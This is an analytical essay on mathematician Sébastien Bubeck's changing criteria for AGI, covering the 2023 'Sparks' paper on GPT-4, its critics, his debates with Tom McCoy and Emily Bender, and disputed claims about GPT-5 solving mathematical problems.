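# Sébastien Bubeck on what counts as AGI and when it will arrive

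## The 2023 claim that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI

Sébastien Bubeck, a French mathematician and AI researcher, led one of the most disputed AI papers of 2023, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". He and his co-authors at Microsoft argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 was an early and incomplete case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with broad abilities at or above human level. Bubeck joined OpenAI the following year and has continued to discuss what would count as AGI and how far off it is. His measure of AGI has changed from the breadth of a model's abilities in 2023, to its ability to find new mathematics, and by 2026 to how long it can think as a human researcher does.

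Bubeck came to AI from optimization theory, the mathematics of finding the best value of a quantity step by step. He was an assistant professor at Princeton, then spent a decade at Microsoft Research, and wrote the book *Convex Optimization: Algorithms and Complexity*, according to the Computer History Museum's short profile, *Sébastien Bubeck*. Training a neural network is an optimization problem, because a computer adjusts a huge number of internal values, called parameters, in small steps that reduce an error. By early 2023 Bubeck was running the Machine Learning Foundations group at Microsoft Research in Redmond.

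GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network that OpenAI trained on a vast quantity of text to predict the next word. To answer, the model predicts one word, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again from the longer text. No step in this procedure deals specifically with reasoning, drawing or arithmetic, so these models' abilities surprised many people in the field, including Bubeck.

### The disputed meaning of AGI

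Whether GPT-4 was a step towards AGI depends on the definition of AGI, which researchers dispute. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) sorted the competing definitions by the choices behind them. Some definitions require a machine to have a body. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, for example, proposed testing whether a machine could go into an average American home and make coffee. Others require humanlike mental processes, perhaps even consciousness, while still others consider only results. OpenAI's definition is based on economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard all of these as value judgments about which abilities matter, and doubt that any technical argument could settle them.

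Definitions of AGI vary widely, even among people who agree that it requires generality. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) has a table of about twenty, including those of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter and of François Chollet. Legg and Hutter measure intelligence by how well an agent achieves goals across many environments, while Chollet defines AGI as a system that can efficiently learn new skills that nobody designed or trained it to have. GPT-4 fails Wozniak's test because it has no arms. It does poorly on Chollet's definition if it cannot retain a new skill, and very well on any definition that mostly counts the topics a system can discuss. So a reader needs to know which definition the Sparks paper uses.

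*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* used the definition of intelligence in Gottfredson's *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement published in the Wall Street Journal in December 1994 with 52 signatories, according to BestHub's summary of the paper, *Can GPT‑4 Be Considered Early AGI?* The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience, and says it is more than "test-taking smarts". *Sparks* set the bar for AGI at human level, as Schreiner noted in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the technology site The Decoder.

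The 155-page paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* made the central claim that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system, as quoted in AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023). The paper based this claim on both the breadth and the level of GPT-4's abilities. GPT-4 handled new and difficult tasks in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology without special prompting, and the paper described its performance as "strikingly close" to that of humans.

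In the passage that Schreiner quoted, they denied that GPT-4 was perfect at what it did, that it came close to being able to do anything a human can do, or that it had motives and goals of its own. Schreiner took the remaining claim to be that GPT-4 showed more general intelligence than older models. That reading seems too modest, because almost nobody would have disputed it, and "an early version of AGI" puts GPT-4 in a different category from its predecessors. The paper's claim depends on the word "incomplete", because the 1994 definition includes planning and learning from experience, and Bubeck himself said that GPT-4 was bad at both.

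### Why the authors set benchmarks aside

AI researchers normally measure a model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In the month of GPT-4's release, Bubeck explained on Ashley Llorens's Microsoft Research podcast, *AI Frontiers* (2023), why he thought benchmarks were nearly useless for the new model.

The main problem was contamination, since a benchmark is only meaningful if its questions were not in the model's training data. Bubeck's team did not know what GPT-4 had been trained on, but they had evidence that the training data included some test material. Google had placed a hidden code in its benchmark suite BIG-bench so that anyone could detect whether a model had been trained on the files, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck concluded that GPT-4 had been trained on all of BIG-bench. He also said that the benchmarks were too easy, and that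 many of the abilities that interested him involve tasks with no single correct answer. If a model's film review differs from the human reviews in the dataset, it may be worse or better, and comparing them does not show which.

Exams for people had a different flaw, which is that they don't test abilities all human candidates are assumed to have. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon one it outscored every human user of the practice website. Bubeck said it was misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire GPT-4 as an engineer. Such interviews don't check whether a candidate will remember tomorrow what happened today, and GPT-4 would not. He was less careful later in the same conversation, when he called the model "absolutely superhuman at coding". Interview puzzles are short and self-contained, so a high score on them is weak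 evidence of an ability to do the weeks of connected work that make up most of the job.

The team used an approach borrowed from psychology instead of benchmarks, according to Synced (2023). They invented tasks, watched how the model responded, and followed up with variations to check whether the responses were consistent and correct. This method is useful when the training data is secret, because a new task is unlikely to be in it. Its drawback is that the researcher who invents the task also decides what a good answer looks like.

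### The tests

In the best-known test, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language mathematicians use to produce diagrams with code. He chose a unicorn because his three-year-old daughter loved them. The drawing was crude and abstract, but the horn, tail and legs were in place. Bubeck was fairly sure that nobody had posted a TikZ unicorn online, so he took the drawing as a sign that the model had the concept of a unicorn. He pointed out that earlier image-recognition networks could label a cat correctly and then fail after a tiny change to the picture, which suggested that they had never had the concept of a cat.

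A follow-up made the test much stronger. The New York Times reported in May 2023 that the team deleted the code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program so that it drew a unicorn again, and the model restored the horn (the article is available as Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*). A memorized drawing could be complete by luck, but to repair a damaged one, a system has to connect lines of code with parts of the animal and notice which part is missing. This is evidence against plain copying, though only for one animal and one drawing language.

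Other tasks combined things that seldom occur together. The researchers asked for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows and resting the laptop flat on them as a platform for the other items. They also asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and GPT-4 wrote a correct proof in passable verse. The proof is in many textbooks, so the novelty lay in the combination. GPT-4 could also use software tools after a brief description. Bubeck said that one could invent an API (a set of commands through which one program calls another), explain the commands in plain English, and have the model solve a problem with them.

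Bubeck's favourite example of GPT-4's failures was a puzzle that asked it to change one digit in a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 so that the total changed in a required way. Changing the first 3 to a 4 raises the total of 588 by 7, changing the first 7 to an 8 raises it by 3, and changing the final 7 to an 8 raises it by 21. A person tries out such changes mentally before answering, but GPT-4 named a digit without doing so, usually a wrong one, and then defended the choice with further mistakes.

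Bubeck traced this to the way a language model produces text. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next word, so later text builds on an early error. The model has no separate place to try an option and drop it. He noted that GPT-4 calculated somewhat better when told to write out every step, although it often skipped one anyway. He thought next-word prediction might be a good way to train an intelligent system but a poor way for the system to generate answers, at least where planning matters.

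GPT-4 also made things up, which researchers call hallucination. Asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it gave gate C2 instead of B3. A second copy of GPT-4 could catch some errors, such as a detail in a summary that wasn't in the original text, and Bubeck expected a full solution to errors of this kind soon. He had no remedy for invented facts about the wider world, and he called it an open question whether language models would ever stop producing them.

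Bubeck guessed that next-word prediction could produce intelligence because GPT-4's training text was so large and varied that intelligence was the only structure that could make sense of all of it. He admitted that this was "kind of a crazy sentence" and that testing it might take decades. He supported it with an experiment on much smaller networks. One was trained only on systems of linear equations, and another on the same equations plus Wikipedia. The first could solve systems with three unknowns, as in its training data, but failed at four or five, while the second could solve those too. Bubeck inferred that varied data had forced the second network to find more general principles. The surprising result shows that unrelated text can help with a narrow skill, but it falls far short of establishing his claim about GPT-4.

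### Lowercase and uppercase AGI

Near the end of the podcast, Llorens distinguished lowercase "agi", meaning systems that are becoming more general, from capitalized AGI, which the field has long treated as a near-sacred goal. Bubeck adopted the distinction. He said AGI had seemed to him an unachievable dream before GPT-4, but general intelligence now looked concrete. He described it as a system that can follow any topic a person raises, reason about it, use tools, and interact with people and with an environment. He thought GPT-4 did this and so deserved the lowercase term.

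GPT-4 fell short of uppercase AGI because it lacked memory and could not easily learn new concepts permanently. Every session began with no trace of earlier ones. A user could explain a new API and GPT-4 would use it well, but the user would have to explain it again the next day, and the only lasting fix was to retrain the whole model. Bubeck saw the two gaps as closely related. "If it had that, I think it would qualify as uppercase AGI," he said.

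This is a more definite standard than the paper's central sentence, and a fairly low one. Bubeck saw no reason why a generally intelligent being would need a body, and he considered the lack of inner motivation a mostly philosophical matter. He also rejected the demand, which one can read into Legg and Hutter's definition, that a general intelligence should cope with every environment and do so in the best possible way. He argued that humans do neither, since they may need months to adapt to a small change in their surroundings. This is a fair objection to universal definitions, but a weaker answer to those who want AGI to be as reliable as a competent person. GPT-4 clearly did not meet that standard, because it could solve olympiad problems and then make a mistake adding two numbers.

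Bubeck gave no date for uppercase AGI, but he described how wrong his earlier expectations had been. As a doctoral student, he had guessed that a computer might beat the best humans at the board game Go by the end of the 2010s, and that language would take about twenty years more. By his reckoning, both came within the decade. Then GPT-4 arrived, which he had not expected to see in his lifetime. He was excited at first and felt lucky to be among the first people to use it, but over the next few days he began to worry. "I do worry where is this going," he said of the compressed timeline, adding that nobody could tell whether the acceleration would continue.

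Bubeck thought the next step was to let a model run its own experiments in a simulator, much as an infant experiments with a ball, because GPT-4 could not yet produce new knowledge such as the proof of an unproved theorem. But he worried that an experiment might also mean running code or going on the internet, and he was not sure people should want an already very capable system to have that freedom.

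### The critics

The paper appeared in March 2023 and, as Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) noted, returned to the news in May when the New York Times wrote about it. The objections were well developed by then, and the one that has held up best is that outside experts could not verify the results, as the Times pointed out. Microsoft's researchers had worked with an early GPT-4, before OpenAI fine-tuned it to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. Getting worse answers from the public version with the same prompts therefore would not have refuted the paper's claims.

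Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for deep learning, made the same point about the training data. OpenAI had disclosed neither GPT-4's architecture nor its training set, and in *Pride goes before destruction, a haughty spirit before a fall*, Marcus accused Microsoft and OpenAI of "substituting press releases for science". He wrote that nobody would finish reading a message from a crank who asked for scientific credit based on a secret machine's output. He added that the claim of general intelligence could not be seriously tested without access to the data, in a passage that lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) reproduce.

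Bubeck's answer, in effect, was the method itself, which was to use tasks unlikely to be in the training set when nobody can inspect it. The repaired unicorn shows that this can work. But by Bubeck's own account, his team couldn't see the training data any more than Marcus could, so they had to judge task by task what was unlikely to be in it. That judgment is convincing for the unicorn, but much less so for a proof about prime numbers or a coding puzzle from a practice website.

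A second complaint was about selection. A striking example does not show how often the model would have produced something as good, or how many other prompts the authors tried. Ece Kamar, herself a Microsoft researcher, told the Times that behaviour of this sort was "not always consistent". Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called the paper an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He pointed out that the authors had conceded in their introduction that their approach was subjective and informal. The concession does them credit, but evidence gathered this way was better suited to raising the possibility of general intelligence than to establishing it. Bubeck and Peter Lee, the head of research at Microsoft, told the Times that they had been unsure how to describe what they saw and chose the title "Sparks of AGI" because it might capture other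 researchers' imagination. Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) reported that Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, saw "some interesting phenomena" in the paper but found its claims "really over-the-top". Ringer worried that people who hear that a system is highly intelligent will trust it when they should not.

Psychologists and cognitive scientists tended to object to the question. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, said that people, including researchers, anthropomorphize any complicated machine, and that treating AI and humans as contestants in a game show was the wrong way to think about either. Andrea Martin of the Max Planck Society called AGI a "red herring" in The Register (2023).

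In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) tried to show by experiment how easily such impressions arise. They were responding to a different paper, which had recovered the geographical coordinates of places from a language model's internal activity and suggested that the model had learned a map of the world. Altmeyer and his co-authors fed noisy coordinates mixed with random numbers into a small, untrained neural network and recovered a rough world map from its activity by the same technique. A pattern inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network understands anything. This is a useful warning, but it bears only indirectly on the Sparks paper, because Bubeck's case rested almost entirely on what GPT-4 could do, such as putting the horn back on a drawing of a unicorn, which an untrained network cannot do.

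A further difficulty, which fewer people raised at the time, is that Bubeck and his co-authors judged only informally that GPT-4 was *generally* intelligent, as opposed to good at many separate things. Psychologists who study general intelligence have a statistical notion of it, the factor *g*, which they infer from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Bubeck and his co-authors borrowed the psychologists' verbal definition without this statistical method. They could hardly have used the method on a single model, because a correlation between tests needs many test-takers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) draws a parallel between the long argument over *g* and the split in responses to the Sparks claim.

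Opinion has since moved some way towards Bubeck. In a Nature commentary, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and their colleagues Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen argued that "by reasonable standards" artificial systems are now generally intelligent, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported. But they could cite later and far stronger models, so one can accept their conclusion and still think the claim was premature for the GPT-4 of March 2023.

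## Public debates over scaling and understanding, 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 Bubeck left Microsoft for OpenAI, the company whose model he had called an early version of AGI. Microsoft said he was leaving "to further his work toward developing AGI" (*Microsoft VP of AI research leaves to join OpenAI*, Silicon Republic, 2024). He had been a vice president overseeing work on small language models, which are meant to match larger systems while running more efficiently (Bass, Bloomberg, 2024). Shortly afterward, he defended scaling in public. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That is a stricter standard than the one in the Sparks paper, which did not assess whether GPT-4 could do a job on its own.

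Over the next six months Bubeck took part in two public debates, first about how far existing methods could go and then about whether language models understand anything.

### Sparks versus embers

On 5 December 2024 Bubeck debated Tom McCoy, a Yale researcher who studies language models, at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. The motion, according to the Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024), was that "current LLM scaling methodology is sufficient to generate new proof techniques" of the kind needed for major open conjectures such as P ≠ NP. Bubeck argued for the motion and McCoy against it. Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data and parameters. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. Theorists have proved that several standard methods cannot settle it, which is presumably why the motion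 specified new techniques.

The motion was hard to defend because Bubeck had to argue that the methods of late 2024 were already enough. Someone could expect language models to become very useful to mathematicians, or expect some future AI to prove P ≠ NP, and still vote against it.

The "embers" in the debate's title came from McCoy's work on how training shapes a model's mistakes. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying a language model as biologists study an animal, by asking what problem it adapted to solve. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, store thousands of seeds a year and have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely on stored seeds much less. A language model adapts to autoregression, or next-word prediction, on internet text. The paper therefore predicted that models would do better when the correct answer was a likely string of words,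 even in tasks where likelihood should not matter.

They tested this with a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How" becomes "Ipx". Anyone who knows the rule can decode nonsense as well as ordinary text, because each coded letter stands for exactly one original. The team took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They then made scrambled versions by replacing some of the words with unlikely ones and shuffling the order, which produced sentences like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When they encoded both sets with a shift of 13, which is common in online forums, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of the scrambled ones.

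McCoy and colleagues explained the gap with Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input is equivalent to finding the output that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well a candidate sentence fits the coded message, and the second how likely the sentence is in general. Only one sentence fits a message in a known shift cipher, so the first factor should be zero for all the others, and the second should be irrelevant. But a neural network only estimates the first factor. If its estimate is above zero for several candidates, the second factor makes the model favour the one that reads most like normal English. With a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer online than 13, GPT-4 wrongly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", a fluent sentence with the right number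 of words.

The same pattern appeared in other tasks. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, but only 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion, but got the answer wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31. The researchers also checked that the cipher errors did not simply come from the way GPT-4 splits words into pieces. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words correctly, so it had the information about individual letters that the task required.

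These results show that some tasks are harder for language models than others, and McCoy and colleagues claimed no more than that. They wrote that they were not arguing that the models were incapable of the tasks, and they mostly used plain prompts, though they knew that asking for step-by-step work could raise the scores. They also acknowledged that the Sparks paper had traced some of GPT-4's planning failures to next-word prediction. They objected to relying on tests designed around human abilities, because such tests tend to reveal what a model has in common with people and miss weaknesses that no person has. This objection applies to some of Bubeck's evidence too, since drawing a unicorn and stacking eggs are tasks one would give a person. However, McCoy's team did not give the cipher tasks to people, so they did not measure how much less people are affected by likelihood than models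 are.

By the time of the debate, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train o1 to work through a chain of reasoning before answering. In October 2024, McCoy, Yao and colleagues, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. The model did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

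McCoy and colleagues also measured difficulty by how much text o1 produced while reasoning. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%, but it used far more text for the second task. It did about equally well at sorting words into alphabetical order and the rarer reverse alphabetical order until they chose lists in which every word began with *i*. On those lists, it did clearly better at alphabetical order. They concluded that training for reasoning "can mitigate but might not fully overcome" the sensitivity to likelihood.

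A related effect appeared the following year in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that R1 decoded a shift cipher correctly, but its reasoning repeatedly cast doubt on the answer because the text "does not make sense in English". Working letter by letter let R1 reach an unlikely answer, though it still treated the unlikelihood as a sign of error. Both o1 and R1 are now old models, and their scores are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

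This evidence is only indirectly relevant to the motion. A new proof technique is almost by definition unlikely given the existing literature, so one would expect a model to find inventing one harder than applying a familiar one. But decoding a sentence is a single task with a single answer, whereas a model working on a proof can try many approaches and discard those that fail. McCoy's evidence is a good reason to doubt that scaling would be sufficient, but a weak reason to think that language models would never invent new proof techniques.

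McCoy also gave a talk, *Understanding the abilities of AI systems* (McCoy, 2024), at the same workshop. Its main question was how far a model's abilities go beyond its training data, and answering it requires comparing what the model does with that data. Like Bubeck's invented tasks, McCoy's method partly gets around the secrecy of GPT-4's training data, because a researcher can estimate from public text that a shift of 13 is more common than a shift of 12 without knowing exactly what OpenAI used.

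Bubeck's optimism was based more on the speed of progress. He later recalled that when Minerva, a mathematics model from Google, could find the line through given points in the plane in 2022, "I fell from my chair." By 2026 the feat seemed so trivial that he had trouble explaining why it had impressed him. A trend like this can justify expecting better models, but the motion was about which methods would produce them, which the trend cannot show.

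### The poll and the "scaling alone" framing

In April 2026, Bubeck talked about such a debate in *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, an episode of the podcast run by his employer, OpenAI. He did not name the event, but he placed it about a year and a half earlier, and the subject matches the Simons debate. He said that a poll at the start found about 80% of the room against the idea that scaling language models would resolve major open problems, and that by the end the split was "more like 50-50".

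One of the debaters recalled these round figures from memory, and they measure how persuasive the discussion was. They are still a useful record of expert opinion, since the audience was at a research workshop and most of it apparently first sided with McCoy. Bubeck thought the doubters were "just so wrong in hindsight", because about eight months later models were beginning to do research-level mathematics.

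Later in the same conversation, the host asked what had made the models so much better. Bubeck said the debate had been about whether scaling alone could lead to research breakthroughs in mathematics, which he called "a wrong framing." He said that OpenAI did a great deal of innovative research besides making models larger, that all of it had to advance together, and that he could not point to any single cause.

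This concedes part of the opposing case. The motion was about whether the current scaling methodology was sufficient. If the breakthroughs also took new research, the 80% may have been right about the motion as worded, even if many of them were wrong about what language models would soon be able to do. Bubeck cannot easily count the later progress as a defeat for the doubters while also saying that it came from more than scaling, unless the doubters were making the stronger claim that language models could never do such work. He remembers them as saying it was "impossible", but a person could vote against the Simons motion without believing that.

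How much Bubeck conceded depends on what counts as the methodology of December 2024. The preview of o1 had been out for almost three months, so a defender of the motion could say that training models to reason was already part of current methods, and that OpenAI then scaled it up. In the Sequoia Capital interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, described reasoning as "a new technique" with room for rapid improvement. The interview's title suggests that scaling and refining the known ingredients might be enough from then on. On this reading, the motion looks much better. But Bubeck did not use this defence in 2026, and his emphasis on continuing research counts against it.

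The concession also gives little support to the view that next-word prediction sets a permanent limit. McCoy did not take that view in print. He and his co-authors expected a model's abilities to reflect everything its developers had trained it to do, so they found it natural that o1 improved when OpenAI trained it to reason. Their results are fairly consistent with Bubeck's later remarks, since in both cases how a model was trained, and not just how much, made a difference. The motion's own example, P ≠ NP, remains unresolved, although the AI proofs of 2026 settled other famous conjectures.

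### The debate with Emily Bender

Bubeck's second debate, held at the Computer History Museum in California on 25 March 2025, was with Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. Bender and her co-authors had popularized the term "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that produces plausible sequences of words without any reference to their meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, had described a heated argument among AI researchers over whether such models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in any important sense. Bubeck and Bender debated a version of this question, which no proof could settle.

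Bender's argument goes back to *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which was written before ChatGPT existed. Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as the relation between that form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate. They argued that a model trained only on text gets only the form, so it has no way to learn what that form relates to, however much text it gets.

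They illustrated the point with a thought experiment in which two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict their replies, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well because it has seen plenty of it. But when the other person is being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give useful help because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

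In the 2025 debate, Bender added that people use context and cues from the speaker to understand each other, and that a chatbot's text makes sense to us only because we make sense of it. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she said that the claim that language models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that the data needed to verify it must not be hidden. In her view, output that looks like reasoning is only a test of how closely the system models its training data.

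Her request for open data is reasonable, and Marcus had made a similar one about GPT-4, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument from form. If a system trained only on text cannot in principle learn meaning, inspecting the text would not change that conclusion. The argument has also become harder to apply, because developers now also train models on images and on feedback about whether their answers are correct. Bender and Koller had allowed that a model might learn some meaning from text combined with other kinds of data. The octopus thought experiment also implies that a system without meaning will fail when it has to deal with something new. When a model gives good advice in a new situation, a defender of the argument has to say either that the situation was not really new or that good advice is not evidence of understanding.

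Bubeck answered that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder". He agreed with Bender that benchmarks do not show understanding, though he thought they showed remarkable progress, from high school mathematics to problems that no person could solve alone. He said that judging understanding requires interacting with the system and probing how deep it can go, as he had done with GPT-4. He also suggested that people ask whether a chatbot had helped them understand more, rather than whether it understood.

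The two positions overlap. Bender said that people supply the sense in a conversation with a chatbot, and Bubeck said that the observer decides whether there is understanding. Bender concluded that the system has no understanding, whereas Bubeck concluded that one should look at what the system can do for its user. By the end, Bubeck said that language models were both parrot and spark, and that understanding was a continuum on which the balance was shifting. He also doubted the term "AI", because he thought the models were intelligent but not in the way that people are.

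Bubeck's reply conflates two tests of understanding. Asking a system unexpected follow-up questions is a serious test, since it can expose a memorized answer, as the unicorn without a horn was meant to do. Asking whether the system helped its user understand something is a much weaker test, because a good calculus textbook would pass it without understanding calculus.

The reply implies that AGI should be judged by what an observer can see a system do rather than by what goes on inside it. The 1994 definition of intelligence in the Sparks paper included understanding complex ideas, and on Bubeck's account of understanding, a model can meet that condition by answering well under close questioning. People can then test for AGI without first agreeing about meaning or consciousness. But two observers who ask different questions may reach different verdicts on the same model, and no fact about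 its inner workings would settle the disagreement.

Bender objected to people assuming that AGI will exist at all, while Bubeck considered AGI plausible. They also discussed ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that some people treat as a measure of AGI. Bender said that any benchmark is only a selection from a much wider world, and Bubeck partly agreed. He had set aside both benchmarks and inner understanding, but he still needed an ability that different observers could judge in the same way. Mathematics came closest, although he told the audience that people would not accept a model's breakthrough until they could fully understand it themselves.

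## Discovering new mathematics as the test of progress

Bubeck had already singled out mathematics in March 2023, in the Microsoft Research podcast on GPT-4. If a model proved theorems that no human knew how to prove, he said, there would be "just no ambiguity" that it could produce new knowledge. He thought it plausible, but not certain, that a later model would do this.

He then raised a harder case, in which GPT-5 proves the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, but no human can understand the concepts in the proof. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. "I guess it is proven, but is that really what we human beings wanted?" he asked. He pointed out that mathematics is also a language between people and that mathematicians don't normally work from the axioms up. He suspected that questions of this kind might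 turn out to be the real test of intelligence.

On the OpenAI podcast in 2026, Bubeck explained why mathematics had been so useful for tracking progress. Everyone agrees on what a question means, and below research level everyone can agree on whether the answer is right. One mistake also ruins a whole proof, however good the rest is, so a model that can sustain a long proof must catch its own errors. Bubeck hopes this ability will carry over to other sciences. He added that answers at research level are harder to evaluate, as two of his own announcements in 2025 had shown.

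### A bound in convex optimization

On 20 August 2025 Bubeck wrote on X that GPT-5 Pro, a version of OpenAI's model that spends longer on each answer, could prove "new interesting mathematics". He had given it a recent paper from his old field, *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* by Guy Barzilai and Ohad Shamir, and asked it to work on an open question from the paper. He checked the proof and found it correct.

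The paper is about gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most neural network training. To find the lowest point of a function f, the method starts somewhere and repeatedly moves downhill:

x₁ = x₀ − η∇f(x₀).

Here the gradient ∇f points in the direction of steepest ascent, and η is the step size. Suppose that f is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and that its gradient changes at most L times as fast as the point moves. Then f never rises from one step to the next if η is below 2/L. Barzilai and Shamir asked whether the drops also shrink, so that a graph of f against the number of steps is itself convex. The first version of their paper proved this for step sizes up to 1/L and gave a counterexample for sizes between 1.75/L and 2/L. It left the range from 1/L to 1.75/L open, and GPT-5 Pro extended the guarantee to 1.5/L.

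A short argument is enough for that bound. Write f₀, f₁ and f₂ for the function's values at three successive points, and g₀ and g₁ for the gradients at the first two. A standard inequality for functions of this type, applied between the middle point and each of its neighbours, gives

(f₀ − f₁) − (f₁ − f₂) ≥ η⟨g₁, g₀ − g₁⟩ + (0.5/L)‖g₀ − g₁‖²,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product and ‖ ‖ the length of a vector. By a second standard inequality, the first term on the right is at least (1/L − η)‖g₀ − g₁‖². The whole right-hand side is then at least (1.5/L − η)‖g₀ − g₁‖², which cannot be negative if η is at most 1.5/L. So each drop is at least as large as the next.

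Before Bubeck's post, Barzilai and Shamir had already put online a second version of the paper, written with Moslem Zamani, that proved the result up to 1.75/L and closed the gap. Bubeck acknowledged this in the same thread. He argued that GPT-5 Pro had not copied the second version, because its proof was different and looked more like a development of the proof in the first. This is decent evidence against copying, but people had already proved a stronger theorem, so the model's result wasn't new and fails the test Bubeck set in 2023.

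Ernest Ryu, who works on convex optimization and was then at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the result exciting but thought the proof was not very difficult for an expert. He said that once he knew which inequality to use, he could have found the stronger human proof in a few hours. The calculation above supports his view, since it only combines two textbook facts.

Later that year Ryu tried ChatGPT on the 42-year-old question of whether Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a faster relative of gradient descent, always converges. He had spent more than 40 hours on it without AI and failed. With ChatGPT he settled it in about 12 hours over three evenings, correcting the model's mistakes and steering it towards approaches he thought were novel. Ryu's theorem was new, unlike GPT-5 Pro's bound, but it was a joint effort, and someone without his training could hardly have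 done his part. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, he and Bubeck both warned that the long AI-generated proofs non-mathematicians post online are usually wrong. Ryu has since joined OpenAI, so he is no longer an independent judge of its models.

### Ten Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, wrote about 1,500 papers and left behind a huge number of questions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks about a thousand of them on a public website. When Bloom marks a problem as open, he means only that he does not know of a solution.

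In October 2025 Bubeck reported that GPT-5 had found an answer to one such problem in an existing paper. His colleague Mark Sellke and the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney then tried the open problems more systematically, and the model returned answers to ten. Bubeck announced on X that AI had begun to accelerate science and that two researchers had obtained solutions to ten Erdős problems over a weekend with GPT-5's help. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, went further and called the problems "previously unsolved".

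Many readers understandably took this to mean ten new proofs. Bloom replied that the post was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't known about that already solved the problems. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Bubeck deleted his post and apologized, saying he had not meant to mislead anyone and that the model had only found solutions in the literature.

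On the OpenAI podcast in April 2026, he called the post infamous and said that people had misunderstood it. The Decoder called the post misleading, which seems fairer. Bubeck knew that these were literature-search results, but they sounded remarkable only because of the problems' open status, and most people don't know how little that status means.

The searches were still useful. In the first case, Bubeck said, the author of the existing paper wasn't trying to solve an Erdős problem and had used different mathematics, so GPT-5 had to recognize that two differently worded statements were connected. A keyword search would probably have missed the connection. But a literature search only shows that a model can find and interpret known results. It doesn't add to mathematical knowledge as a new proof does, so the ten answers scored zero on the 2023 test.

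It can be hard to tell from a model's output alone whether a proof is new or comes from existing work. The model may write out a complete proof without citing the paper it comes from, and the user may not know that paper. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, which Bubeck and 13 co-authors published in November 2025, includes a cautionary example in which researchers received a correct proof and later found the argument in earlier work.

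That paper was much more careful than the posts. It listed the 1.5/L bound among rediscoveries of known results and claimed only four new mathematical results, which the co-authors had checked and described as "modest in scope". One concerned an Erdős problem on which Sawhney and Sellke were stuck at the last step until GPT-5 suggested how a single number that breaks a pattern restricts all the others. This meets Bubeck's test as worded, because nobody had known how to prove the theorem. But it is weaker evidence of what a model could do alone, since two strong mathematicians had done everything except the last step.

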